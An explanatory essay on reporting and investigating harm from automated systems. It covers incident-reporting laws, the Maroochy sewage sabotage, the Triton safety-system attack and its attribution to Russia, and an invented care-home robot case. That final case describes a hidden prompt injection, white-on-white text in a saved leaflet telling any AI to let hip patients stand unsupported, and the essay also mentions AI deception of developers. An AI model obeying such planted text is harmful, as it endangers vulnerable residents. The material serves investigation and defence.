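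New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the act as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, companies have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. A company that is slow to make that determination can therefore report more than three days after the incident.

California's definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Of the triggers in the table, only this definition, which New York has adopted, mentions an outsider tampering with a system, and its unauthorised-access clause applies only if someone is killed or injured.

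The American rules described here probably would not cover the delivery robot that broke a woman's wrist. The crash order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, the California and New York laws cover a few very large models, and the robot is not a medical device. The injury might have to be reported under Article 73 if European regulators classed the robot as high-risk and the fracture as serious harm.

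### Near misses and missing narratives

Article 73 requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. The American crash order requires a physical impact, so Waymo did not have to report the Austin school bus violations under it. The California and New York laws cover one kind of event even if it hurts nobody, which is a model deceiving its developer. The medical device rules, the oldest of the five, are the broadest because they also cover harmless malfunctions that could cause harm if they happened again. About 90 of the reports on TruDi apparently concerned such malfunctions or less serious harm.

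A general duty to report near misses would be hard to write. A fleet of cars that drives millions of miles a week often brakes late or passes too close to somebody, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open where a near miss becomes an incident. They also warn that many automated alerts burden the people who have to check them. It would be easier to require reports of specific events that matter, such as passing a stopped school bus or moving off after a collision before anyone has checked for an injured person, and to leave the rest to a confidential voluntary system like aviation's.

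Even when a report is mandatory, the public may not learn what happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes its crash data, explains that companies may claim confidentiality for the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its permitted operating area, and the narrative of the crash. A properly filed claim keeps the information secret until the agency's lawyers rule on it. The published data also gives the month of the crash but not the day. A reader might learn that a named company's car hit a pedestrian in June, but not how it happened.

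This is nearly the opposite of the practice in aviation, where the narrative is published without the names of the people involved. Some secrecy about crashes is reasonable, since a narrative can reveal to competitors how a company's software works, and NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow. The FDA's method seems better because it publishes the narrative of a device report and replaces only the protected passages with a code, so a reader can see where text was removed and on what legal ground.

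The crash data has the same gap as the TruDi reports, because companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. After its first report, a company must update the report if it receives new information, but the order does not require it to look for any. For driver assistance, this rewards the maker that knows least about its own cars, as Ford's and Tesla's totals showed.

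Other incentives discourage reporting. A report can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or a bad headline, while an event that nobody outside the company has noticed usually has no consequences for the company. The law allows penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, so withholding a single report for a year could cost about $10 million, but this deters only a company that expects the regulator to find out. A company can also report on time and leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did in San Francisco. US law removes one reason not to report by providing that a device report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

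### Public incident databases

People outside companies and regulators keep their own records. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and publishes a ranking of contributors to encourage more submissions. AIAAIC, another public collection, also takes submissions. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm.

These databases include events that no law covers and that a company might never detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitoring, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But much of what gets in depends on press coverage. An injury in a large American city is more likely to appear than the same injury in a town without a newspaper, and a widely read investigation can add several years of events in a week. A rising total may therefore reflect journalists' interest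 as much as the machines' behaviour.

The entries are also hard to count. TruDi could count as one incident, because one product may have had one fault, or as at least ten, because ten patients were injured. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The AI Incident Database uses several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. The databases are most useful to investigators for finding similar cases, whose original records they can then check.

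### Investigators who do not work for the maker

Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency is less able than it was to read and follow up injury reports. One unit that tested medical AI, partly by trying to make it fail, had about 40 people in early 2025 and lost about 15 of them to layoffs and departures. A unit that wrote policy on such devices lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. A government spokesperson said that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting. Most AI devices reach the American market without tests on patients, because makers can cite an earlier device that had no AI, so finding faults depends heavily on reports made afterwards.

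The NTSB can examine a crash itself instead of relying on reports, but nobody has an equivalent duty to examine a surgical navigation system after a stroke in Fort Worth. In 2017, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. Such a board could demand logs and software from any company, publish its findings, and build expertise that hospitals and local police forces lack.

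The objection to a single board is that algorithms are used in many industries, and investigating each one takes different knowledge. An investigator of TruDi, for example, needs to know how surgeons work inside the skull, which a car crash investigator won't know. Some fields already have bodies with this kind of knowledge, such as England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines patient safety without assigning blame. A smaller team of software specialists, lent to whichever body is leading an inquiry, would probably do more good than a new board that had to learn every field.

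In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles, with powers to require information and enter premises. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can examine a single crash in depth without waiting for a defect to show up in statistics or relying on a law firm the operator has hired. The system is not yet fully running. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole act into force from the second half of 2027.

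## The Maroochy sewage spills, 2000: sabotage first taken for a faulty installation

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, a district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, Australia, began to malfunction. Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation of a new control system, was sending the pumps commands by radio, but for weeks the engineers blamed the installation. The system was an ordinary remote-control network with no AI. Its engineers still had to work out whether a machine had gone wrong or somebody had made it do harm, as in the case of the delivery robot's raised threshold.

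### Why faults were the sensible first guess

The shire had 142 pumping stations. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had just installed a small computer at each one to take instructions from a control room and send back alarms by two-way radio. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the trouble from late January 2000. Until then the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day, but the number rose sharply. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the control room, stations lost contact with it, and settings changed.

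Mark Tripcony, the utility's operations coordinator, said that staff first suspected a neighbouring control system or badly implemented software (Crawford, 2006, *Utility hack led to security overhaul*). New systems often have faults, and the utility's new system already had a few every day. Sabotage was also almost unheard of. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss), which draws largely on the court record, calls this the first widely known case of someone maliciously breaking into a control system.

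The utility asked Hunter Watertech to check everything and reinstall the software. This tested the installation theory, because a clean installation should have removed any mistakes made in the first one. The faults continued, but that alone did not prove sabotage, since the installers could have repeated their mistake. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage, noticed that settings kept changing in ways the system could not have made automatically. At first nobody could trace the changes, because the system kept no log of commands. In early February Hunter Watertech added a program that recorded all the radio traffic.

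### Settings that changed back

At about 11 one night, an engineer changing the settings of some pumping stations saw them change back. This went on for about half an hour, and Tripcony said it convinced the utility that somebody was interfering.

A fault does not usually keep undoing an engineer's changes for half an hour as he makes them, in a system with no function for undoing them. At most, a fault might corrupt a setting, or a badly written program might restore an old one. The remaining innocent explanation was that a colleague was working on the same stations, which the utility could check by asking its staff.

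Hunter Watertech's investigator, a Mr Yager, reached the same conclusion from the radio log. Many of the harmful messages carried the identification number of pumping station 14. He went to the station, found it working properly and saw no sign of tampering. He then gave the station a new number, 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March, messages from "station 14" arrived during another series of malfunctions. Yager blocked them for a while, but the intruder changed numbers and briefly shut him out of the network.

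By then about seven weeks had passed since the faults increased. The engineers knew the cause but could not keep the intruder out or identify him. The utility sent workers to run the pumps by hand, and on 26 March a station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped, roughly 2 per cent of what the shire treated in a day. Crawford's article mentions millions of litres, but Abrams and Weiss and Idaho National Laboratory agree on the lower figure. The sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. Over the whole episode, sewage reached parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel and killed marine life.

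### The arrest and the evidence

Boden had worked for Hunter Watertech for about two years. On 23 April an intruder disabled alarms at four pumping stations between about 7:30 and 9 p.m. Police stopped Boden's car around 10 p.m.

Accounts of the arrest differ. Abrams and Weiss write in their summary that he was caught by coincidence in a traffic stop, but in their fuller account, drawn from the court record, he was already under surveillance. Nearly six years later, Tripcony remembered private investigators watching the bridges towards Brisbane and police running the car off the road after an intrusion at 6:30 in the morning. He may have merged two days, so the court record is the safer source for the timing.

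Nobody had seen Boden interfere with the system. The case against him depended on what was in the car:

- A computer of the type used in the pumping stations had a serial number showing that it should have been in Hunter Watertech's possession. It carried the same identification number that the intruder had used that evening.
- A two-way radio was set to the shire's frequencies, and its serial number matched a supplier's delivery note to Hunter Watertech.
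- A laptop held Hunter Watertech's software for changing the stations' settings. A police computer expert testified, without challenge, that someone had run it at least 31 times between 7 and 19 April and again on the evening of the arrest.

Boden told police that everything in the car was his own, and that he used the laptop for study, letters and his family's business.

The strongest evidence was that the times when someone had switched the laptop on and off matched the intrusions in Yager's log. Hunter Watertech made the log and had an interest in the outcome, but the laptop came from Boden. If the company preserved the log before police examined the laptop, it could not have made the log match a laptop it had never seen.

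Investigators could learn little from the laptop about the earliest faults, because someone had reloaded most of its software on 28 February. The acts for which the jury convicted Boden also began at about that date. Some of the faults in January and early February may therefore have come from a faulty installation, as the engineers first thought.

The number of faults was a poor guide to whether the police had arrested the right man. Abrams and Weiss report evidence that the problems associated with the attack stopped when Boden was arrested in April. Idaho National Laboratory found that the overall number of faults did not return to normal until October, because the earlier interference had caused so many problems. Both can be true, but an investigator who only counted faults would not have seen a clear end to the trouble in April.

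### The defence

Boden argued that system faults or staff mistakes could explain some of the messages. He pointed to three sets of identical messages sent on one day under three different identification numbers. The prosecution attributed only one set to him, and if something else had produced the other two, it might have produced all three.

Mr Lewer, a former project engineer on the installation, replied that all three messages came from the program for changing settings, and that people trying to repair the damage had sent the other two. Yager agreed and ruled out a mechanical cause. Both men had worked for the installer, so their answer deserved scrutiny, but it was plausible. It also helped the defence in one respect, because if authorised staff were sending messages identical to the saboteur's, the content of a message could not show who had sent it. Investigators needed its timing,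 its identification number and the laptop.

In October 2001 a jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts: 27 of misusing a restricted computer, two of stealing and one of wilfully causing serious environmental harm. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to reimburse the council for the clean-up. He appealed, disputing that the evidence could support the verdicts, according to Queensland Judgments, a law-reporting service. In May 2002 the state's Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence unchanged. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in June 2003. His partial success suggests why each harmful command needs its own proof, since someone who sabotaged a system may not have caused everything that went wrong in it.

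### Who benefited

Boden resigned from Hunter Watertech on 3 December 1999 after a disagreement and asked the council for a job at about the same time. The council told him to ask again later, then turned him down in January. Abrams and Weiss conclude that he wanted to get even with both organisations, and if they are right, money was not his motive.

The finding of sabotage benefited Hunter Watertech, because the alternative was that it had installed a faulty system, and its own employee led the technical inquiry. But the finding also reflected badly on the company, since the culprit was its former site supervisor and used equipment from its stock. The company reportedly spent more than A$500,000 on putting things right, while the council spent A$176,000.

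The utility had the most to gain from a finding of sabotage. The environmental regulator was trying to prosecute it, and Crawford writes that the utility had to "let it slip" to the authorities that it believed someone was hacking its system. The regulator would have had good reason to be sceptical, because a public body with a new and unreliable control system had polluted a canal and was now blaming an intruder.

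The utility was telling the truth. The serial numbers, the supplier's delivery note and Boden's laptop all supported its claim, and the utility had produced none of this evidence. A regulator that had dismissed the claim because it was convenient for the utility would have prosecuted the utility on a false account of the cause.

The utility also had failings. Abrams and Weiss found no security policies, no defences against intruders and no emergency plan, and no sign that the contract with Hunter Watertech covered security. On a fault tree, Boden's commands and a system that accepted them would sit under the same AND gate, because the spills required both. Abrams and Weiss acknowledge that someone with Boden's knowledge could potentially have defeated better protection. Better records, however, would probably have exposed him sooner.

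### What "somebody gained" is worth

The rival's gain in the delivery robot's case was equally likely whether the collision was sabotage or an accident. Even a gain that is somewhat more likely after sabotage is only weak evidence of it. The numbers here are invented and are not estimates for Maroochy. Suppose that 1 per cent of incidents involving a type of machine are sabotage, so that 10,000 incidents include 100 acts of sabotage and 9,900 accidents. Somebody gains from every act of sabotage and from 80 per cent of accidents, for example when a competitor wins customers, a repair firm gets work, or a manager finds an excuse for a missed target. Suppose also that investigators find a command with no authorised sender in every case of sabotage and in 1 per cent of accidents, so that such a command is 100 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident.

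| What investigators know | Acts of sabotage that fit | Accidents that fit | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an incident happened | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Somebody gained | 100 | 7,920 | About 1.25% |
| A command had no authorised sender | 100 | 99 | About 50% |

Learning that somebody gained raises the chance of sabotage by a quarter of a percentage point, because it rules out few accidents. The unexplained command rules out 99 accidents in every 100, but it does not settle whether there was sabotage, because accidents are much more common to begin with.

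The result depends heavily on how often innocent people send unexplained commands. Maroochy's own staff sent messages that looked like Boden's while they were repairing the damage. If hurried repairs produced unexplained commands in 10 per cent of accidents instead of 1 per cent, the table's last row would have 990 accidents and the chance of sabotage would be about 9 per cent. Yager's new number for station 14 removed the main innocent explanation for later messages under the old number, so each of those messages was much stronger evidence of sabotage than an unexplained command in a busy log.

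### What motive can and cannot do

Motive became useful at Maroochy once the engineers knew that somebody was directing the pumps. Witnesses testified that the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff were likely to, so there were probably few suspects. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 people knew enough and each was equally likely to be the intruder, which gives each a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that every saboteur has a serious grievance, but only one innocent engineer in 30 does. Learning that Boden had quit after a dispute and failed to get a job would then raise his chance from 5 per cent to about 61 per cent, before anyone checked the other 19 for grievances. That would be reason enough to watch him, but not to convict him.

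The same grievance would have been weak evidence that sabotage had occurred at all, because an organisation may well have an aggrieved engineer even when the cause is an accident. Among 20 innocent engineers, the chance that at least one has a serious grievance is about 49 per cent. On these figures, finding an aggrieved engineer would raise the chance of sabotage only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

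The timing of Boden's grievance could easily have misled investigators too. The faults increased in the month when the council turned him down, but the two could well have coincided even if he had done nothing. At the end of an installation project, the new system goes into service with its mistakes still in it, and the contractor's staff look for other work.

Motive can therefore narrow a list of suspects once other evidence has shown that someone directed the harm, but it cannot show that anyone did. At Maroochy that evidence came from the reversed settings and the false station number. Motive can also point to the wrong suspect, because a saboteur, such as a state, might leave a false trail by choosing a target that already has an obvious enemy. Investigators needed the contents of Boden's car to show that he was more than a plausible suspect.

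## The Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017: a first inquiry that missed the attacker

Engineers at Maroochy could investigate faults that recurred day after day, but those at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia had only one unexplained shutdown to examine in June 2017. They blamed a malfunction and restarted the plant. The intruders who had caused the shutdown stayed in the network and caused a larger one two months later.

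A *safety instrumented system* shut the plant down. Its sensors and controllers are separate from those that run the plant, and it stops the process automatically when it detects dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure. Like the pump controls at Maroochy, it used no AI.

E&E News, an American energy news service that published a detailed account, identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast. Hart Energy also reported this. No company had publicly named itself as the victim by October 2022, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a review for the American research organisation MITRE.

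### Two shutdowns

On a Saturday evening during Ramadan, a safety controller made by the French company Schneider Electric took part of the plant offline. Only a skeleton crew was at work, and everything else seemed normal. Investigators examined the mechanics and the engineering but not computer security, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). They concluded that the controller had malfunctioned, and the plant restarted after about a week.

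The safety system shut part of the plant down again at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, and again the operators saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. (Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives 7 August, but E&E News mentions a weekend shift, which fits 4 August, a Friday and so part of the Saudi weekend.) This time the trouble affected six controllers, and the engineers investigated further. They found unexplained traffic between the office network and the workstations used to program the plant's equipment, although the two were supposed to be isolated from each other.

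The plant called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which owned 37.5 per cent of the plant. Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security specialist on that team, found malicious files on an engineering workstation. Investigators later named this software Triton, or Trisis.

The intruders probably did not want either shutdown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed Triton to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while it appeared to work normally. Instead, the software caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down, as they were built to do. The supposed malfunction in June was therefore the safety system working properly. Nobody was hurt in either shutdown, but the plant lost about a week's production each time, and a successful attack could have led to an explosion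 or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

### Who missed what in June

Gutmanis told a conference in Miami in January 2019 that the June inquiry was "insufficient" and had allowed the intruders to stay in the network for two more months. According to Dark Reading, he said that the plant had called in Schneider, which collected the controller's logs, checked its mechanics, studied the data in its laboratory and addressed what it believed was a mechanical problem. E&E News also reported that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant in June.

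Schneider replied that it had not been on site. In its version, the plant took the controller offline, removed its main processors and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California. The processors lost their memory as soon as they lost power, so they held nothing that could reveal an attack. Schneider tested whether they could still perform their safety function, found no fault and sent them back.

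Both sides had an interest in their own version. Gutmanis was not at the plant in June. His employer at the time owned part of it, so it was convenient to blame a careless supplier. Schneider preferred a version in which its customer had destroyed the evidence and never mentioned a possible attack. A visitors' log or a dated service report would settle whether Schneider's engineers were at the plant.

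The two accounts agree that nobody looked for interference, which matters more than their dispute. If Schneider's account is right, the laboratory's result should have reopened the inquiry, because a healthy controller had shut down a plant that seemed to be running normally. The plant consulted security specialists only after the second shutdown. Still, a malfunction was a sensible first guess. Jeffries and colleagues call Triton the first publicly reported malware to target a safety system of this kind, so engineers in June had no earlier public case to alert them to the possibility of an attack.

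### Four explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses* to counter the habit of choosing a likely explanation and then collecting support for it. Analysts using it list all the reasonable explanations, then take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each of them. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour, because a single fact often supports several explanations.

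Applied to the Saudi plant, the method gives the following table. The marks are judgements, and another analyst might change a few of them.

| Evidence | Equipment failure | Operator error | Stray malware | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known in June** | | | | |
| A controller shut down while the plant seemed normal | Fits | Fits | Weakly against | Fits |
| Few engineers were at work that evening | Fits | Weakly against | Fits | Fits |
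| The laboratory found no fault (Schneider's account) | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| **Found after August** | | | | |
| The second shutdown involved six controllers | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Unrelated malware had been in the plant for years | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Someone had connected to engineering workstations from the office network | Weakly against | Fits | Weakly against | Fits |
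| The malicious files matched the exact model and software version of the plant's controllers | Against | Against | Against | Fits |
| Someone deleted traces of those files once the inquiry had begun | Against | Weakly against | Against | Fits |

The evidence available in June does not rule out any of the four explanations, so the finding of a malfunction was a guess. The unrelated malware is consistent with all four, so it does not help identify the cause, although someone who found it first might easily have blamed it.

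The match between the files and the plant's controllers is stronger evidence than the rest of the table, since nobody writes software for one version of one safety controller by accident, so adding up the marks would be a mistake. The files showed only that somebody had prepared an attack, not that the attack had caused the shutdowns. The timing links the two. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, prosecutors allege that the June shutdown came within minutes of the tampering, and that in August the software spread to other controllers within hours before a safety feature caught it.

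The "targeted attack" column fits every observation in the table, which should make an analyst cautious. A skilled and secretive attacker could explain almost any evidence, including the absence of any trace, so a suspicious engineer who relied on the table alone could blame hackers for every unexplained fault. The explanation is worth believing only if it predicts something that the others do not.

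### A cheap check

In June, the most useful question was whether anybody had sent new instructions to the controller just before it shut down. Each explanation predicts a different answer:

- If the equipment failed, nobody sent anything.
- If an operator made a mistake, an employee sent instructions and can say why.
- If stray malware was responsible, the workstation has an unfamiliar program on it but sent the controller nothing written for that model.
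- If somebody attacked the plant, the workstation sent instructions that no employee can account for.

The engineers could have compared the workstation's activity records for that evening with the staff rota. Prosecutors allege that the intruders used stolen credentials, so the records might have named a real employee, as in the delivery robot's case. A phone call to that employee would have settled whether they had used the workstation. The loss of the controller's memory would not have affected these records, because the workstation was a separate computer.

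The check could have failed if the intruders had erased the records or the workstation had kept too few of them, but it would still have been worth doing. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers had put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand and that checking the records would have cost $5,000 in staff time. If the check were certain to reveal an attack, it would be worth doing whenever missing one would cost more than $5 million, or more than $10 million if the check worked only half the time. Petro Rabigh sells more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $170 million a week, and a missed attack could also kill people.

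### From an insider to Iran

Once Gutmanis's team knew that somebody had interfered with the controllers, they interviewed staff because they could not yet rule out an employee. They then found that the plant had badly configured the barrier between its office and control networks, which let an outsider move from one to the other. The intruders had also become careless and left their tools behind. These findings made an insider look less and less likely.

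Suspicion then fell on Iran, Saudi Arabia's regional rival. Suspected Iranian hackers had wiped tens of thousands of Saudi Aramco's computers in 2012, and investigators found signs that a group linked to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's network. *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* (Paganini, 2017) reports that CyberX, a security company that had analysed samples of Triton, said in December 2017 that Iran had probably developed it. FireEye, the American security company the plant had hired, and its competitor Dragos declined to name anyone.

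The case against Iran was weaker than it looked. As at Maroochy, a grievance alone could not identify the culprit, and Iran's rivalry with Saudi Arabia was public knowledge long before the attack. The probes were better evidence, but several groups may break into a large oil company's network, so finding one there does not connect it to Triton. Iranian hackers also had little record of breaking into complex industrial control systems.

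FireEye said only that the attack was "consistent with a nation state preparing for an attack". Jeffries and colleagues explain this judgement by noting that the software was expensive to develop, offered no obvious way to make money and could have caused physical destruction, which is unusual for criminal gangs. This reasoning supports blaming a state but doesn't identify which one. The conclusion also suited the companies involved, since few people expect a plant to keep out a foreign government. Schneider's head of cybersecurity described the attackers as having "unlimited resources", but they had come in past a poorly configured firewall, and their software had failed twice.

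### The link to a Moscow institute

On 23 October 2018, FireEye published a different answer in *TRITON Attribution* (2018). It stated with "high confidence" that the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, which the Russian government owns, had supported the intrusion. FireEye gave several reasons:

- A single user had been testing hacking tools since at least 2013, and some of the tested files were identical to ones the intruders used. When the intruders had trouble running one program on their victims' computers in 2017, the user soon tested a modified copy, and the intruders tried again the next day.
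- One tested file contained what seemed to be a user name. It belonged to a man in Moscow whose old social media profile described him as a professor at the institute.
- The intruders had used an internet address registered to the institute to scout targets, to carry out part of the intrusion and to read news about Triton.
- Some of the files had Russian names, and their creation times fitted a working day in Moscow.
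- The institute had departments that worked on protecting critical infrastructure and on developing weapons, so it probably had the necessary expertise.

FireEye withheld some evidence, so outsiders cannot assess all of it. The company also considered whether employees of the institute had acted without permission. It thought this highly unlikely, because they would have had to run a risky operation from their employer's network unnoticed for several years.

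FireEye's conclusion was narrower than many later descriptions of it. The tools it traced were others that the same intruders used, and it had no "specific evidence" that the institute had or had not developed Triton itself. Yet four years later, Jeffries and colleagues wrote that FireEye's incident-response arm, Mandiant, had assessed "with high confidence" that the institute developed the malware.

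Russia had seemed to lack a motive. Its relations with Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and King Salman visited Moscow two months after Triton was discovered. Dmitriy Frolovskiy, a political analyst in Moscow, told E&E News that a Kremlin-directed attack on a Saudi plant looked "quite strange". Others have since suggested that the plant was a convenient place to practise, or that Russia wanted the option of disrupting a competitor in petrochemicals. These explanations are reasonable, but people could have come up with similar ones for almost any country once they knew it was responsible.

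### A false trail at the Winter Olympics

Someone might also have planted the Russian clues. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware later called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' website, ticketing and wireless network. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had long been hostile to the South and part of the malware matched software from Lazarus, a hacking group that Western governments link to North Korea.

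Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the closest match was a forgery. Program files can contain a hidden record of the tools that built them. The record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a Lazarus file but did not fit the rest of the program, so somebody had copied it in. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers with a series of attacks that included this one, and alleged that they had tried to make it look like North Korea's work. Russia denied involvement, but it had a possible motive, since Olympic officials had barred its team from competing under the national flag because of doping.

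Motive and technical evidence both seemed to point to North Korea, but an investigator could not safely treat one as confirming the other, because a forger who wants to blame somebody else will choose a culprit with a plausible motive. The motive then makes the planted clue more convincing without being independent evidence that it is real. There was also reason to doubt North Korea's motive that week, because it had sent athletes to the Games and its leader's sister to the ceremony.

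Investigators can guard against faked clues by asking how hard each one would have been to fake. In the Triton case, the Russian file names would have been easy to fake, since anyone can type in Cyrillic. The working hours are also weak evidence, because Moscow and Saudi Arabia keep the same time and an employee at the plant working normal hours would have left a similar pattern. The institute's internet address is stronger evidence, because a forger would have needed to control part of its network.

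The testing record is the hardest evidence to explain away. A forger would have had to start testing tools in 2013 or 2014, attach a Moscow researcher's name to one of them, and time the tests in 2017 to match the intruders' difficulties. Only the intruders or somebody watching them closely could have done that. Boden's laptop was convincing for the same reason, because it was used at times that matched events an unconnected person would not have known about.

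### Sanctions, charges and a general denial

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute on 23 October 2020. In June 2021, a grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and the Justice Department unsealed the charges on 24 March 2022. He faces one count of conspiring to damage an energy facility and one of attempting to do so, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and one count of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, with a maximum of five. A week later, the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) announced sanctions on Gladkikh and two of the institute's managers. It also stated that the institute had developed Triton, a claim FireEye had not made.

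That announcement was part of a package of measures responding to the invasion of Ukraine, when the United States had a strong reason to publicise Russian misconduct. But the grand jury had indicted Gladkikh eight months before the invasion, so prosecutors did not build the case because of it.

Sanctions do not require a trial, and an indictment is only an accusation. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a court will probably never test the evidence against Gladkikh, who is presumed innocent.

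No detailed Russian answer to the Triton accusations seems to exist. RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020) reported that the Russian embassy did not reply to questions about the 2020 sanctions and that Moscow routinely denies such allegations. The institute did not respond to E&E News. Its website had described the work of Gladkikh's department as research into threats to critical infrastructure, which implies that the work was defensive. A general denial carries little weight, and silence is not an admission, because a government would probably respond the same way whether or not it was responsible.

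The confidence that the public evidence justified at each step was therefore uneven:

| Date | Claim | Main public support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Somebody attacked the plant deliberately | Software written for its exact controllers | Very high |
| December 2017 | A state was behind it | Cost, lack of profit, destructive purpose | Moderate |
| December 2017 | That state was Iran | Rivalry, earlier attacks, unrelated probes | Low |
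| October 2018 | The Moscow institute supported the intrusion | Testing record, internet address, user name | High |
| October 2020 and March 2022 | The institute built Triton | Its expertise and links to the intruders; the Treasury's statement | Moderate to high |
| March 2022 | Gladkikh personally installed it | Detailed allegations that no court has tested | Moderate |

Even if every American claim is correct, the public evidence does little to show whether senior officials in Moscow ordered an attack on this plant. Katie Nickels, who worked on MITRE's catalogue of hacking methods, told E&E News that people use "attribution" to mean different things, from identifying the person at the keyboard to identifying a threat group. Investigators should state whether they have identified a person, an organisation or a country, and give a separate level of confidence for each.

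### When to call in security investigators

In June, the plant needed someone to ask whether the shutdown was deliberate, which didn't require knowing any of these names. Nobody on its inquiry had that job. Dark Reading notes that engineers, not security staff, usually look after safety systems. Phil Neray of CyberX told the same publication that the plant had never clearly decided which team was responsible for checking that its security controls worked.

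Jeffries and colleagues recommend that companies train operators to recognise possible attacks and arrange in advance to call outside specialists. A workable rule is to bring in security investigators whenever a machine has caused harm or been stopped by its safeguards, and either somebody finds an unauthorised command or change or the safety inquiry cannot confirm a cause by testing it. They should join before anyone cuts the power, replaces parts or puts the machine back into service.

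This threshold is deliberately lower than the one for handing an American transport investigation to the FBI, which requires circumstances that reasonably indicate a crime. The security investigators would join the safety inquiry and not take it over. The rule would produce false alarms, because some equipment faults never get a confirmed explanation. A small company could not afford a full forensic inquiry each time, but in most cases an hour with the activity records would be enough. By Schneider's account, the June shutdown met the second condition once the laboratory had found nothing wrong. The delivery robot case met the first as soon as somebody noticed whose login had raised the robot's threshold.

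A joint inquiry needs one person who receives everybody's findings. In August 2017, Schneider was analysing the malware while Gutmanis's team was examining the plant, but the plant had told Schneider to communicate only with FireEye. Gutmanis says he first heard Schneider's results at a conference the following January. The two kinds of investigator should share the machine's records but keep interviews with staff separate, so that technicians still speak freely.

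They should also keep their own notes off the affected network. Prosecutors allege that, several weeks after the second shutdown, Gladkikh broke into one of the refinery's file servers to find out how it had responded.

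## Robots and AI agents: tracing a harmful action to its source

The Saudi plant's safety controllers took instructions from engineering workstations, so the logs of a few computers might have shown whether anyone had interfered. A robot that runs on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, takes instructions in ordinary words, which may come from a nurse's request, a resident's notes or an email from a stranger. If the robot hurts someone, an investigator has to establish which of those words, if any, led to the injury and who wrote them.

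### A fall in a care home

In an invented case, a care home has a wheeled robot with two arms that fetches drinks and steadies residents as they stand up. Staff send it requests through a phone app. A language model reads those requests, the robot's standing instructions, the residents' care plans and a shared folder of documents. It also receives pictures from the robot's cameras, and it writes out what the robot should do next. A conventional program turns that text into movements.

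Mr Hale, aged 86, has recently had a hip operation. His care plan requires someone to support him until he has both hands on his walking frame. One afternoon at 3:10 the robot helps him out of his armchair, and its hands open before he reaches the frame. He falls and breaks his arm. Investigators have at least five explanations to consider:

- The model had the right information and misjudged the moment to let go.
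- The home's manager had added a bad rule to the standing instructions: "Release residents as soon as they are upright, so that they keep their strength."
- An outsider had emailed the home an exercise leaflet, which a member of staff saved in the shared folder. A sentence in white letters on a white background told any AI system reading it to let hip patients stand without support.
- Somebody had stolen a nurse's account and used the app to tell the robot to let go of Mr Hale.
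- A motor in the robot's hands lost power.

### Matching records to causes

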